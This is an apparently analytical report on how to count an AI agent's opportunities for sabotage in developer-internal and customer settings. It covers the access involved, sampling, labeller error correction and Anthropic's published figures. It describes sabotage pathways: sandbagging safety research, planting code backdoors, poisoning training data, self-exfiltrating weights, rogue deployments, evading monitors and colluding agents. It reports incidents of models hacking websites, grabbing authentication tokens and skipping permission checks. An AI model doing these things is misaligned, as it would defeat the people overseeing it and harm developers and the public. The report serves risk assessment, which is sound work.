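# AI Agents Inside AI Companies and in Customers' Hands: Do Measured Opportunities for Harm Carry Over?

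## Two settings for the same model, and what counts as an opportunity

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools. It can run code, change files, search the web or operate other software, and it takes in the result of each step before choosing the next. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes how, unlike chatbots that only answered questions, the models behind products such as Claude Code and Claude Cowork execute code, manage files and finish tasks that span several applications. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sells these products to customers, and its own staff use them too.

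The access that makes an agent useful usually also lets it do damage. One worry is sabotage, meaning an agent's own harmful tampering with an organisation's systems, research or decisions. The term excludes honest mistakes and harm that a user asked for. Customer records provide a large sample in which to look for sabotage; Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions. But the same model may do different work inside the company that built it, such as editing the code that trains its successor, so a rate of bad behaviour measured in customer use may not hold there.

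Any comparison needs a common unit, which here is the episode, meaning one agent run from its instruction to its end, with all its actions. If an engineer asks an agent to repair a failing test, and the agent reads a dozen files, edits two, reruns the test and stops, that is one episode. So is a run that lasts all day and makes a thousand tool calls. Published figures often use other units (tool calls, messages, "exchanges"), and nobody can convert those into episodes without knowing how long the runs were.

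### Who runs the agent, and for what

Internal use means that an AI developer's staff or systems run agents for the developer's own work. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes this use in unusual detail. Anthropic used the model heavily for coding and generating data, and more widely in research, model training, security and the safeguards on its released products. The agent worked with frequent human interaction in some cases and without it in others. The model could handle many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days, though not with full reliability. By August 2026 Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged into its production codebases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

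Some models never leave this setting. The Next Web also reports that Anthropic has no plans to release a system it calls Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, a model Anthropic supplies to a few outsiders. Model 2 has no customer records, so any customer rate applied to it must come from a different model. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) had such cases in mind when they defined "internal deployment" as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it, in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research. Internal use is broader because it also includes a developer's own work with publicly sold models.

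Customer use covers the agents that outside users run through the developer's products or its programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software call the model. Coding is the main use here too. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls are to do with software engineering* reports that about half of the tool calls on Anthropic's public API come from software engineering, while customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce account for a few percentage points each. Customers' agents also work alone for long stretches. The longest Claude Code runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months. It is harder to establish which systems these agents can access. Anthropic (2025), in a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, noted that API users can connect the model to whatever powerful systems they like and will not always tell the model, or Anthropic,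 what effects those systems have in the world.

Limited early access counts as customer use because outsiders run the agents for their own purposes, but these outsiders represent customers in general poorly. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to a small set of outside customers after deploying it internally. Later it split one model into two configurations, which it describes in the system card (the document that reports a model's tests at release). Fable 5, for general use, has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 is for a small number of trusted partners and has the relevant safeguards lifted. Pooling the records of both would average over two sets of safeguards and two very different populations of users.

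Test and training runs, in which a developer or someone acting for it runs agents to evaluate or train a model, are a third setting. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* treats high-risk evaluations and training separately from other internal agent use, and mentions outside organisations that test models before release. There is good reason to leave these runs out of the other two counts, because a test designer may plant a temptation on purpose, and the number of opportunities then reflects the designer's choices rather than ordinary work. The runs can still have real consequences. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, points to evaluations in which Claude had unintended internet access. Anthropic discovered this only in a retrospective review of 141,006 runs, which found three incidents in which the model had hacked real websites.

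Contractor feedback platforms are hard to classify. Anthropic pays outside vendors whose workers converse with models and rate the answers. Roughly 50,000 people had this access between May 2025 and April 2026, and The Next Web puts their output at around 133 million exchanges. Although the workers were outsiders, a software flag meant only for internal use applied to their traffic and switched off both the filters against biological weapons and the logging. Judged by purpose, the platforms belong with test and training runs, since the work is used to improve and evaluate models. The large number of exchanges doesn't imply many opportunities for sabotage, because the conversations were mostly short, and a short conversation without tools gives a model little to tamper with. The case matters more as a warning that lists of settings can be incomplete. Anthropic later wrote that its February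 2026 risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

The same people can also start using a model for a different purpose. In spring 2026, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. That counts as customer use, even though Anthropic had not sold them anything.

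### From opportunities to attempts

An opportunity is a point in an episode where the agent could take a harmful action, specified in advance, with the access it has. One such action is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model) to computers outside its developer's control. An agent that repairs the storage system holding the weights may have an opportunity to do this, while one that tidies a spreadsheet on an isolated laptop does not.

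The definition is close to what safety researchers call an affordance, a word Stix and colleagues use for the resources and openings through which a system can affect the world. An affordance is a standing feature of the agent's surroundings, whereas opportunities come at particular points and can therefore be counted. They depend on the access the agent actually has, so the unintended internet connection in Anthropic's evaluations created opportunities. Opportunities also count if the agent doesn't notice them. An agent that overlooks nearly all of its opportunities has a low propensity to take them, but this doesn't reduce the number it had.

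A setting's opportunity profile consists of the kinds of opportunity it presents and how often they arise. Public documents usually describe the kinds but not the frequency. Anthropic, for example, acknowledges that Mythos Preview has the opportunity to perform most of the harmful actions considered in its risk assessment. This rules out the argument that the model lacks access, but it leaves open whether such opportunities arise in every second episode or once in a hundred thousand.

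Conditional propensity is the probability that the agent attempts the harmful action, given an opportunity. Putting the pieces together for one kind of action in one setting:

expected harmful attempts = episodes × opportunities per episode × conditional propensity

"Expected" here means the average over many repetitions. Where several kinds of action matter, the analyst applies the formula to each kind and adds the results. The formula is true by definition as long as all three numbers come from the same setting, but it becomes an empirical claim once someone multiplies the propensity from customer records by the number of opportunities inside the developer.

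Suppose the harmful action is deleting the records of what agents have done. Internal agents often work on the systems that keep these records, so suppose they have a hundred times as many opportunities per episode to delete them as customers' agents do. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Internal use | Customer use |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Opportunities per episode | 0.5 | 0.005 |
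| Opportunities in total | 500,000 | 5,000 |
| Conditional propensity | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected attempts | 50 | 0.5 |

The model is equally inclined to misbehave in both columns, but the developer should expect fifty attempts among its own agents, while customers should expect half of one. If the attempts are independent of each other, there is a 61 per cent chance that even a perfect search of the million customer episodes would find no attempts. An analyst who knew the true customer rate, one attempt in two million episodes, and applied it to internal use would underestimate the internal rate by a factor of a hundred. Using the rate per opportunity instead removes this error, but only because the example assumes equal propensities. The number of attempts also depends on volume, so customers would see about fifty if they ran a hundred million episodes.

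An attempt does not necessarily cause harm. In its own estimate, Anthropic also separates whether the model attempts the action from whether the action succeeds despite monitoring and security. Expected harm is the expected number of attempts multiplied by the probability of success and the severity of a success. If controls inside the developer stopped nine in ten of the fifty attempts, five would succeed, and five deletions at a company that trains frontier models might matter far more than five at an online shop.

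Multiplying by these further factors is a simplification. Severity does not always add up across attempts. Anthropic judged that a handful of leaks could do serious damage, whereas deliberately poor work on safety research would have to happen very often before it led to catastrophe. Monitoring can reduce attempts as well as their success, because an agent that expects to be caught may hold back. Anthropic concedes that a misaligned model could in principle decide not to act at all for this reason. Conditional propensity may therefore differ between two settings merely because the agent believes it is being watched in only one of them.

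### Where the distinction came from

Developers have long used models in-house before selling them; OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its release. In an Apollo Research primer of April 2025, Stix and colleagues made the first extended argument that this internal use deserves separate treatment. They argued that internal systems may be assessed less than public ones, because outside release brings several rounds of testing and a published account of the results. They expected safeguards to differ too, because a developer can use a model internally before adding the safeguards meant for the public, and has less commercial reason to add them when no customer will see the product. Internal systems might also have permission to read and change their own weights, training code or oversight tools. They called their comparison speculative and said that no public evidence existed on what access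 internal systems had.

Later disclosures support part of this. Model 2 had not been through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests when the company described it in August 2026, and the flag on the contractor platforms shows how an internal exemption can spread to people it was never meant for. However, Anthropic said in 2025 that it was far less able to monitor deployments at third parties than its own. A developer's agents may therefore have fewer filters against misuse but be watched more closely, so it would be a mistake to call either setting safer in every respect.

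In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues announced a pilot report that October that assessed both settings together. They concluded that the risk of sabotage leading to catastrophe was very low but not negligible. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by the independent evaluation nonprofit METR, also describes the conclusion as covering internal and external use. The pilot report focused mainly on internal use. Seven of its nine routes to harm ran through Anthropic itself, and the other two ran through other AI developers and major governments. Anthropic reasoned that its own agents would get the most powerful access earliest, would be closest to large-scale computing power, and could do the most through sabotage to alter the course of AI development. It also thought that goals like self-preservation would be most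 salient to a model used internally.

Most of those reasons concern opportunity and severity. The one about self-preservation concerns propensity. If it is right, a model might be more likely to take a given opportunity for harm inside its developer than at a customer. An analyst relying on customer records could then misjudge the risk inside the developer, even after counting every opportunity correctly. Which factors in the formula, measured on customers, still hold inside the developer?

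## Listing what agents can reach in each setting

Of the factors in the formula, the number of opportunities depends most directly on access. An analyst therefore starts by listing, separately for internal use, customer use, and test and training runs, what the agents can reach and what harm they could do there. Each line of the list has five entries:

1. The asset, meaning something an agent could damage, steal or misuse.
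2. The agent's permission, meaning what it may do with the asset.
3. The harmful action that this permission allows.
4. Whether anyone could undo the action, and how soon they would have to act.
5. Who would notice.

For an agent that writes examples for training the next model, the asset is the training set, which the agent has permission to add to. It could add examples that skew the new model's behaviour. Staff could delete these before training starts, but afterwards they might have to retrain the model. The people who spot-check the data would have the best chance of noticing them.

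The permission needs to be specific. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three modes in which users of Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, can share a folder with the agent: read only, read and write, or read and write without deleting. Each mode needs its own line because it allows different harms. The last two entries belong together, because a review hours later can limit the damage from a planted bug but cannot undo the theft of a file. Anthropic considers after-the-fact monitoring unsuitable for actions that nobody can undo, which leaves controls that block the action before it happens.

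### The eight pathways

The third entry is the hardest to fill in, because someone has to think of the harmful actions in advance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which is mainly about Claude Opus 4.6, offers a starting point. It describes eight "pathways", which are intermediate events that could help bring about a later catastrophe. Six involve Anthropic's own systems and two involve customers. Anthropic rates how often the model would have to misbehave for a pathway to end in catastrophe, and how difficult the hardest single action would be. Neither rating estimates how often opportunities arise.

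An agent sandbags diffusely on safety research when it deliberately does poor work across many tasks, for example by writing buggy code, running experiments slowly or misdiagnosing faults. It needs no special permission, only to be assigned some of the work. Each act is easy, but the agent would have to keep this up without performing suspiciously worse than it does on other work. In February, Anthropic thought sandbagging was unlikely to more than quadruple the time a given experiment or safeguard would take, because people were still involved in every critical part of the research. A customer's agent can also sandbag, but this affects safety research only if the customer does such research, as universities and independent safety groups do.

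Targeted sabotage of safety research takes a few well-chosen acts, such as tampering with an experiment so that its result reverses. The agent must be able to change the code, settings or output of an experiment that people will rely on. Anthropic believes it could reverse most of this damage if somebody caught it reasonably quickly. Customers' agents often have similar access to a customer's own analyses, so they could tamper in much the same way. This would usually do less harm, because a falsified sales forecast affects one firm, while a falsified safety test could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

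Code backdoors are hidden weaknesses that a later model could find and exploit. To plant one, an agent must get its code into the developer's shared codebase, and at Anthropic a person must review each change first. A customer's coding agent may have the same kind of access to the customer's code, but it has no access to the developer's code.

An agent could also poison the training data of future models if it can write to the data or to the programs that generate it. According to Anthropic, this would take far more data than a model can produce in a single transcript, so one lapse would not be enough. Most customers do not train models, so their agents lack this opportunity. A company that trains an existing model further on its own data might let an agent prepare the examples, which would give the agent a smaller opportunity of the same kind.

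Self-exfiltration requires access to the weights and an outside connection that can carry several terabytes. Customers who use a model through a product or an API never hold its weights, so their agents could not copy them without breaking into the developer's systems. Ordinary customer records therefore contain no direct evidence of how a model behaves when its weights are within reach. Customers who run an open-weight model hold the weights, but anyone can download those, so copying them would make little difference.

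A persistent rogue internal deployment is a copy of the model that runs on the developer's systems for more than a few days, with reduced safeguards and no monitoring. To launch one, an agent would need access to either the specialised chips that run models or a privileged connection to the API. Anthropic worries more about single successes here than in targeted sabotage, because even one launch could have serious consequences. A customer's agent can start further agents on the customer's account, but this is a weak counterpart at best, because they would run at the customer's expense and with whatever safeguards apply to that account.

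The other two pathways involve customer use. Research sabotage at other AI developers with large resources follows the same pathways as the internal cases, and the access needed depends on the pathway. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to build competing frontier models with its tools, which should keep large, long-running deployments of this kind rare, but Anthropic admits that privacy limits its enforcement. It also expects some frontier developers to use the model.

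An agent could sabotage decisions in major governments with little technical access. If it selects and summarises what officials read, it could slant the material over many exchanges without permission to change anything. Anthropic expects governments to adopt AI cautiously, and it treats their restricted use as a moderate reason to think this pathway is unlikely to succeed. It does not make this claim about any of the six internal pathways.

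Most customers' agents can reach nothing that matters to these pathways, but agents at a rival developer could reach almost everything that internal agents can. Anthropic believes governments account for a large majority of the sabotage risk outside frontier AI developers. An analyst should list rival developers and governments separately from ordinary businesses, even if they account for a tiny share of the episodes.

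### The same list by asset

Sorting by asset makes the two settings easier to compare. The entries below are typical cases rather than an inventory of any one company, and the internal ones draw mainly on what Anthropic has published about its own systems.

Internal use:

| Asset | Permission an agent may have | Harmful action | Can anyone undo it? | Who would notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research code | Edit, run, propose changes | Plant a flaw or falsify a result | Mostly, if they find it before others build on it | Researchers, code reviewers |
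| Training data | Write or edit examples | Skew a future model | Easily before training, at great cost afterwards | Staff who filter and spot-check data |
| Weights | Run the model, rarely copy it | Copy the weights outside the company | No | Security staff, the employee who must approve access |
| Compute | Start and stop jobs | Delete others' jobs or run an unauthorised copy | Jobs can restart, but work may be lost | Colleagues who miss their jobs or track the chips |
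| Monitoring systems | Edit code, process logs | Weaken checks or delete records | Code yes, records only from a backup | Safety researchers, if other records survive |
| Credentials | Use those supplied for a task | Use them for something else | Staff can revoke them but not what the agent did with them | Security staff, the owner |

Customer use:

| Asset | Permission an agent may have | Harmful action | Can anyone undo it? | Who would notice? |
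|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production databases | Read, or read and write | Delete or alter records | Yes, with a recent backup | The customer's operators and users |
| Payments | Prepare, or send up to a limit | Pay the wrong party | Sometimes, through the bank | Finance staff, the party left unpaid |
| Email | Read, draft or send | Send a message nobody authorised | No, once someone has read it | Recipients, the account's owner |
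| Customers' code | Edit, run, propose changes | Plant a flaw | Yes, but not harm done since release | The programmer, code reviewers |

Code has nearly the same entries in both tables, and deleting a customer's records resembles deleting a colleague's jobs. In these cases, data from customer use at least include relevant actions. The customer table has no counterpart to the developer's weights or monitoring systems, and collecting more customer episodes would not change that.

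The settings also differ in who might notice an attempt at sabotage, which the cells in the last column don't show. Inside Anthropic, several overlapping systems and many colleagues might notice. For outside users, Anthropic had no monitoring aimed at sabotage in February 2026, apart from channels through which users and researchers could report problems. Detection therefore depended largely on the customer, and an attempt the customer missed would probably not appear in Anthropic's figures either.

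Sandbagging on research and slanting a briefing fit these tables badly, because in both pathways the agent misuses its own work rather than an asset it has permission to use. To include them, the analyst has to add rows for tasks, such as judging whether an experiment succeeded or summarising intelligence for a minister.

Test and training runs need a third list, separate from the two tables. The evaluations in which Claude unexpectedly had internet access ran on dedicated infrastructure that Anthropic says has no access to its sensitive internal systems. An analyst who copied the internal table would have listed training data and weights that these agents could not reach, and omitted the real websites that they could.

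### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

The update on Claude Mythos Preview shows how much of such a list a developer is willing to publish. Anthropic acknowledges that the model had the opportunity to take most of the pathway actions, and gives two details about its access. Staff used the model in applications that draw on computing resources, but it did not have permission to manage access controls, the rules for who may reach which systems.

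The statement about access controls mainly affects the credentials line of the internal table. The model should not have been able to give itself or another agent new permissions in the ordinary way. But this does not restrict what it could do with the permissions it had, which Anthropic says occasionally included "relatively sensitive internal access". The weights, which have their own line in the table, are better protected. A second employee must approve access requests, and limits on outgoing traffic make a large transfer slower and easier to detect. Even so, Anthropic rated its weight security, together with other blocking measures and after-the-fact monitoring, as only a weak mitigating factor against self-exfiltration. Anthropic relied more on the model's apparent lack of inclination to escape and on the company's view that an escaped copy could do only limited harm.

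The line for compute is based on two incidents in which Mythos Preview deleted large numbers of jobs on a cluster (a group of linked computers). Anthropic believes both deletions were inadvertent. Mistakes like these are not sabotage, but they prove that the model had the permissions it would need to delete jobs on purpose. Anthropic's automated monitor flagged both exchanges, but a later filtering stage, which concentrates on high-risk pathways, did not pass them on to a researcher.

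Anthropic considered only the six internal pathways for this model. It reasoned that the lack of general access reduced the risk from outside use enough to leave out the external pathways. A limited release reduces the number of outside episodes, and therefore the expected number of attempts, but it doesn't determine what the agents in those episodes could reach. Trusted partners later received Mythos 5 through a project to secure critical software, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog. Early customers may well have more sensitive systems than average.

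If the customer list is short, the developer could check more directly by recording whether any customer is a government or a frontier AI developer and asking what the agents there can reach. The August report restored both external pathways and argued separately that external use carries less risk.

### How the lists go wrong

An analyst who relies on policy documents will list the permissions that people meant to grant, but agents may have others in practice. Cowork's designers restricted its agents to approved internet addresses, then learned from an outside report that approving an address also approved every function available there, including one through which a user's files could leave the user's control. Anthropic has fixed the flaw and now suggests treating each approval as a grant of capabilities. A list can also overstate an agent's reach. For example, it might include the user's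 whole hard disk, when Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders the user has shared.

It would be unsafe to treat an action as out of reach merely because its entry reads "only with human approval". Claude Code originally asked the user before it changed files, ran commands or used the network, and Anthropic found that users approved about 93 per cent of these requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so the figure does not show that people would approve 93 per cent of harmful ones. But Anthropic also observed that the more requests users saw, the less attention they paid to each.

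An incident in Anthropic's August report combines several of these problems. As ai.rud.is recounts, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that ran without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Neither logging nor automated monitoring covered the employee's use of AI, and people discovered the deletion only because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. A list based on the intended set-up would have been wrong about what these agents could do and who would notice.

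Many agents also inherit the access of the person who starts them. Claude Code runs on the user's machine and can use that person's files, command line and network connection, within the limits the user sets. It can therefore reach different things on an accountant's laptop than on the laptop of an engineer who maintains the training cluster, and a single entry for "Claude Code" would hide that difference. Cowork instead keeps the user's login details outside the virtual machine and gives the agent a temporary access token, which staff can revoke without locking out the user. Anthropic has not decided whether agents in general should have their own identities or inherit their users' permissions, but suspects the answer is a blend.

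An agent's access may also grow during an episode. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 aggressively acquired authentication tokens during internal pilot use. Once an agent has such a token, the permissions listed at the start no longer cover everything it can reach, and the analyst should judge its later opportunities by the wider access. The lists also change when a company revises its access policy. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access had become routine.

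Finally, several agents together can reach more than any one of them. Suppose one agent can read confidential research but cannot send anything outside the company, while another has an internet connection but cannot see the research. Neither can leak the research alone, but they may be able to if they share a folder or a message channel. If agents can pass information to each other, the analyst should therefore list what they can reach as a group. Channels between agents are easy to overlook. When Anthropic staff discussed a security test on their internal chat system, somebody pointed out that some of the company's agents read the chat too.

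Anthropic argues that its agents communicate in plain text that people or automated monitors can read, so somebody would probably notice a harmful plan that spread to hundreds of agents over several days. This argument is reasonable for large conspiracies but weaker for two or three agents working on one task for an hour.

People outside the company can check few of these entries. The office of US Representative Casar wrote to Anthropic again after the company disclosed that its models had hacked real websites during evaluations. In the letter, the office treats some questions as not fully answered, including which internal systems a compromised model could reach.

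## Counting opportunities in company and customer records

A list of what agents can reach shows which kinds of opportunity exist in a setting, but the opportunity profile must also include how often they occur. Those frequencies have to come from records of what agents did and what access they had at the time. To count opportunities, the analyst chooses a unit, samples each stratum (a group of episodes alike in task, access and supervision), labels the opportunities in the sample, corrects for the labeller's mistakes, and reports the result as an interval. Anthropic and OpenAI have published a good deal about how much work their agents do, and Anthropic has studied its customers' agents on a large scale, but none of these publications contains a count of opportunities.

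### Choosing a unit

Records usually measure activity in episodes, tool calls or agent-hours (one agent running for one hour), and the choice of unit can determine which setting looks more dangerous. In the invented example below, internal agents work quickly on long jobs, while customers' agents do short jobs and spend much of their time waiting for someone to reply.

| | Internal use | Customer use |
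|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tool calls | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| Agent-hours | 2,000 | 400 |
| Opportunities | 100 | 20 |
| Opportunities per 100 episodes | 10 | 2 |
| Opportunities per 1,000 tool calls | 0.5 | 2 |
| Opportunities per 100 agent-hours | 5 | 5 |

Internal use presents five times as many opportunities for harm per episode as customer use, but customer use presents four times as many per tool call. The rates per agent-hour are equal. Each rate is correct, and multiplying it by the volume in the same unit gives the same total for that kind of use. Mistakes come from comparing rates without their volumes, or from multiplying a rate per tool call by a number of episodes.

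Episodes are the best unit for this comparison, because sabotage can stretch over many calls and it is often hard to tell from a single call what the agent can access. Agent-hours are the worst, since they may include time when the agent does nothing. Claude sessions at Anthropic spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input, according to Anthropic research on employment cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, an Apollo Research report (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026).

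Analysts also need a rule for counting opportunities. Suppose an agent has permission to delete log files throughout a run of 200 steps. The run contains 200 opportunities if the analyst counts every step, or one if the analyst counts each asset once per episode. Either rule works if the analyst applies it in both settings and when estimating conditional propensity. If agents delete the logs in one of every 10,000 such runs, their propensity is 1 in 10,000 if each asset counts once per episode, or 1 in 2 million if every step counts. Combining the propensity from one rule with the opportunity count from the other would make the expected number of attempts wrong by a factor of 200. The examples below count each asset once per episode.

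### Sampling and labelling

Opportunities for the worst actions probably cluster in a few kinds of work, which makes simple random samples inefficient. Suppose an analyst wants to know how often internal agents could weaken the monitoring systems. Of a million episodes, 10,000 involve work on those systems, and half of these contain an opportunity. A random sample of 1,000 episodes would include about five opportunities, but could easily include two or nine by chance. If the analyst instead draws 500 episodes from the monitoring work and 500 from everything else, the first 500 give the rate for monitoring work to within about four percentage points. The analyst can then estimate the overall rate by weighting each group's rate by its share of all episodes.

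Finding no opportunities among the second 500 episodes is still compatible with a rate of up to 0.6 per cent. Since that stratum holds 990,000 episodes, it could contain almost 6,000 opportunities, more than in all the monitoring work. Checking a list of permissions can resolve this with less effort than taking a bigger sample. If the list shows that agents on other work have no way to change the monitoring systems, the analyst can set their rate to zero, with only as much confidence as the list's accuracy warrants.

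The labeller, who may be a person or a language model, then has to decide whether the agent could have taken the harmful action, regardless of whether it did anything suspicious. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, changed one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Nothing in this account suggests misbehaviour, but an agent with that access may well have been able to damage other people's training jobs. A labeller could check this better from the records of the agent's permissions than from the transcript, which mainly contains what the agent chose to do.

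People cannot label everything by hand, so a model has to do most of the labelling while people check a sample. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read all the output of their Claude agents. Anthropic already works this way when it uses a Claude judge to decide whether internal Claude Code sessions succeeded. Opportunities are harder to label than success because a permission the agent never used may not appear in the conversation.

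### Correcting for the labeller's mistakes

Two numbers describe how good a labeller is. Sensitivity is the share of episodes with a real opportunity that it flags, and specificity is the share of episodes without one that it leaves unflagged. The share of all episodes that it flags is then:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose 1 episode in 1,000 contains a real opportunity, and the labeller has a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent. In a million episodes, it correctly flags 950 of the 1,000 real opportunities and wrongly flags 9,990 of the other 999,000 episodes. Under 9 per cent of the 10,940 flags are real. An analyst who counted every flag as a real opportunity would estimate a frequency of 1.094 per cent, about eleven times the true figure.

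Rearranging the equation removes the error:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, this is (0.01094 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00094 ÷ 0.94 = 0.001, or the true 0.1 per cent.

But the analyst has to know the specificity very precisely. If it were 98.9 per cent instead of 99, the same flags would give a corrected share slightly below zero, and if it were 99.1 per cent, they would give 0.21 per cent, double the true share. If people check 2,000 episodes that contain no opportunity and find that the labeller wrongly flagged 20, the specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 98.6 to 99.4 per cent. That would put the corrected share anywhere from zero to nearly 0.6 per cent.

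When opportunities are rare, it is much more efficient to check the flagged episodes. If people read 1,000 of these at random and find 87 real opportunities, the analyst multiplies the share of episodes flagged by 8.7 per cent and divides by the sensitivity, which again gives about 0.1 per cent. The 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 0.08 to 0.12 per cent, taking the sensitivity as known. But sensitivity is hard to measure, because only about one in 20,000 unflagged episodes contains a real opportunity. The analyst could instead take episodes in which the permission records already establish an opportunity and calculate the share that the labeller flags.

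The interval should also allow for sample size and for similarity between episodes. In the example, a sample of 10,000 episodes would produce about 109 flags. Even with both error rates known exactly, the corrected share could be anything from zero to about 0.3 per cent. A million episodes would narrow this to between 0.08 and 0.12 per cent, but only if they were independent. Pistillo and colleagues mention that OpenAI ran around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to produce a machine-checked solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Those runs shared a goal and probably much the same access, so they add far less information than 10,000 unrelated episodes would. An analyst can allow for this by treating whole projects or users, rather than episodes, as the independent units, which usually widens the interval.

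### Anthropic's study of its customers' agents

On the customer side, Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy comes closest to a count of this kind. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API and had Claude classify each one from the surrounding instructions and conversation. Only 0.8 per cent of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent, and 80 per cent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval.

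The 0.8 per cent, about 8,000 calls, is reassuring about what customers' agents do, but it doesn't measure how often they could do harm. It counts irreversible actions taken, so it includes an email sent exactly as instructed but misses an agent's opportunity to delete a customer's database if the agent never does so. It also leaves out reversible actions, such as planting a flaw in code, which many opportunities for sabotage involve. The true rate of opportunities could therefore be higher or lower than 0.8 per cent.

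Labelling error matters more here than sample size. If the almost one million calls are independent, chance would move a share of 0.8 per cent by less than 0.02 percentage points. But if the labeller wrongly marked a hypothetical 0.5 per cent of reversible actions as irreversible, more than half of the actions counted as irreversible would be reversible.

For human involvement, Anthropic does give the direction of the error. When its staff checked the labels, Claude was nearly always right when it said a call had no human involved, but it sometimes saw a human where there was none. For instance, a transcript may contain a user's message only because the agent is moderating it. The 73 per cent of calls labelled as having a human involved is therefore an upper bound. If Claude wrongly saw a human in one in ten of the calls that had none, the share with no human would rise from 27 to 30 per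 cent. If it did so in three in ten, the share would rise to 39 per cent.

Supervision was also less common on complex tasks. Claude found human involvement in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67 per cent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler or searching on its own for unknown security flaws. If a developer's staff give agents a larger share of complex tasks than customers do, the overall customer average would overstate how closely people supervise agents inside the company.

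Anthropic sampled individual calls, so long coding jobs count for more in the averages than their share of episodes. An agent that makes 500 calls is a hundred times as likely to contribute a given call as one that makes five. Some of the riskiest groups of calls also appear to be security tests that customers ran. One group consisted of requests to build hidden ways of stealing API keys, and Anthropic believes that many such "data exfiltrations" are evaluations. Its labels do not separate these tests from real work, so a count based on them would include opportunities that testers planted.

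Privacy restricts the study further because Anthropic's researchers cannot read the underlying customer data by hand, and their system drops any group of similar actions that involves too few customers. The omitted groups could include the government offices and rival AI developers that matter most to the external pathways. Anthropic also cannot reliably link separate API requests into sessions, so it cannot group the tool calls into episodes. It can see only part of a customer's system, and a person may review an agent's work later without leaving any trace in the API.

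The ban on reading customer data also makes the correction harder. People can't check a sample of customer flags, so the analyst would have to use error rates from elsewhere. Anthropic validated its labels against internal data where possible, but a labeller that works well on a developer's own code may do worse on unfamiliar business software. Suppose that 0.1 per cent of episodes contain an opportunity in both settings, and that the labeller's specificity is 99 per cent internally but 98 per cent on customer records. It would flag 2.09 per cent of customer episodes. Correcting that figure with the internal specificity would give 1.16 per cent, so opportunities would wrongly appear more than eleven times as common in customer use as in internal use.

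Claude Code has fewer of these problems, because Anthropic runs the product itself and can follow a session from start to finish. Anthropic later analyzed about 400,000 interactive sessions that about 235,000 people ran between October 2025 and April 2026. A session may contain several instructions, but it is much closer to an episode than a tool call is.

The study's one measurement of Anthropic's own staff also comes from Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per internal session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. For customers, the study reports interruptions per turn, the stretch from when Claude starts working to when it stops. Users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted Claude in 5 per cent of turns, and experienced users in around 9 per cent. At 9 per cent, a session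 would need about 37 turns to reach 3.3 interruptions. Without the average number of turns per session, we can't tell whether staff or customers step in more often, and the study may define interventions and interruptions differently. Experienced users also let Claude act without approving each step more often, in over 40 per cent of sessions for those with 750 sessions of experience, compared with roughly 20 per cent for newer users. A fair comparison would therefore match Anthropic's staff with customers who have used the tool about as much.

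### How much agents work inside the developers

The internal figures are larger and more recent, but most measure how much work agents do. Pistillo and colleagues quote two from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time, and Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a high-level request while people supervise, redirect it and approve the results.

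With 30,000 agents running day and night, the company would get through about 5 million episodes a week if each run took an hour, or 210,000 if each took a day. The 26 per cent share is more relevant to risk, since an agent that leads a task probably takes more steps between human checks. But the share would rise whether Claude led a project to speed up a small program on an isolated machine or one to rewrite the monitoring systems.

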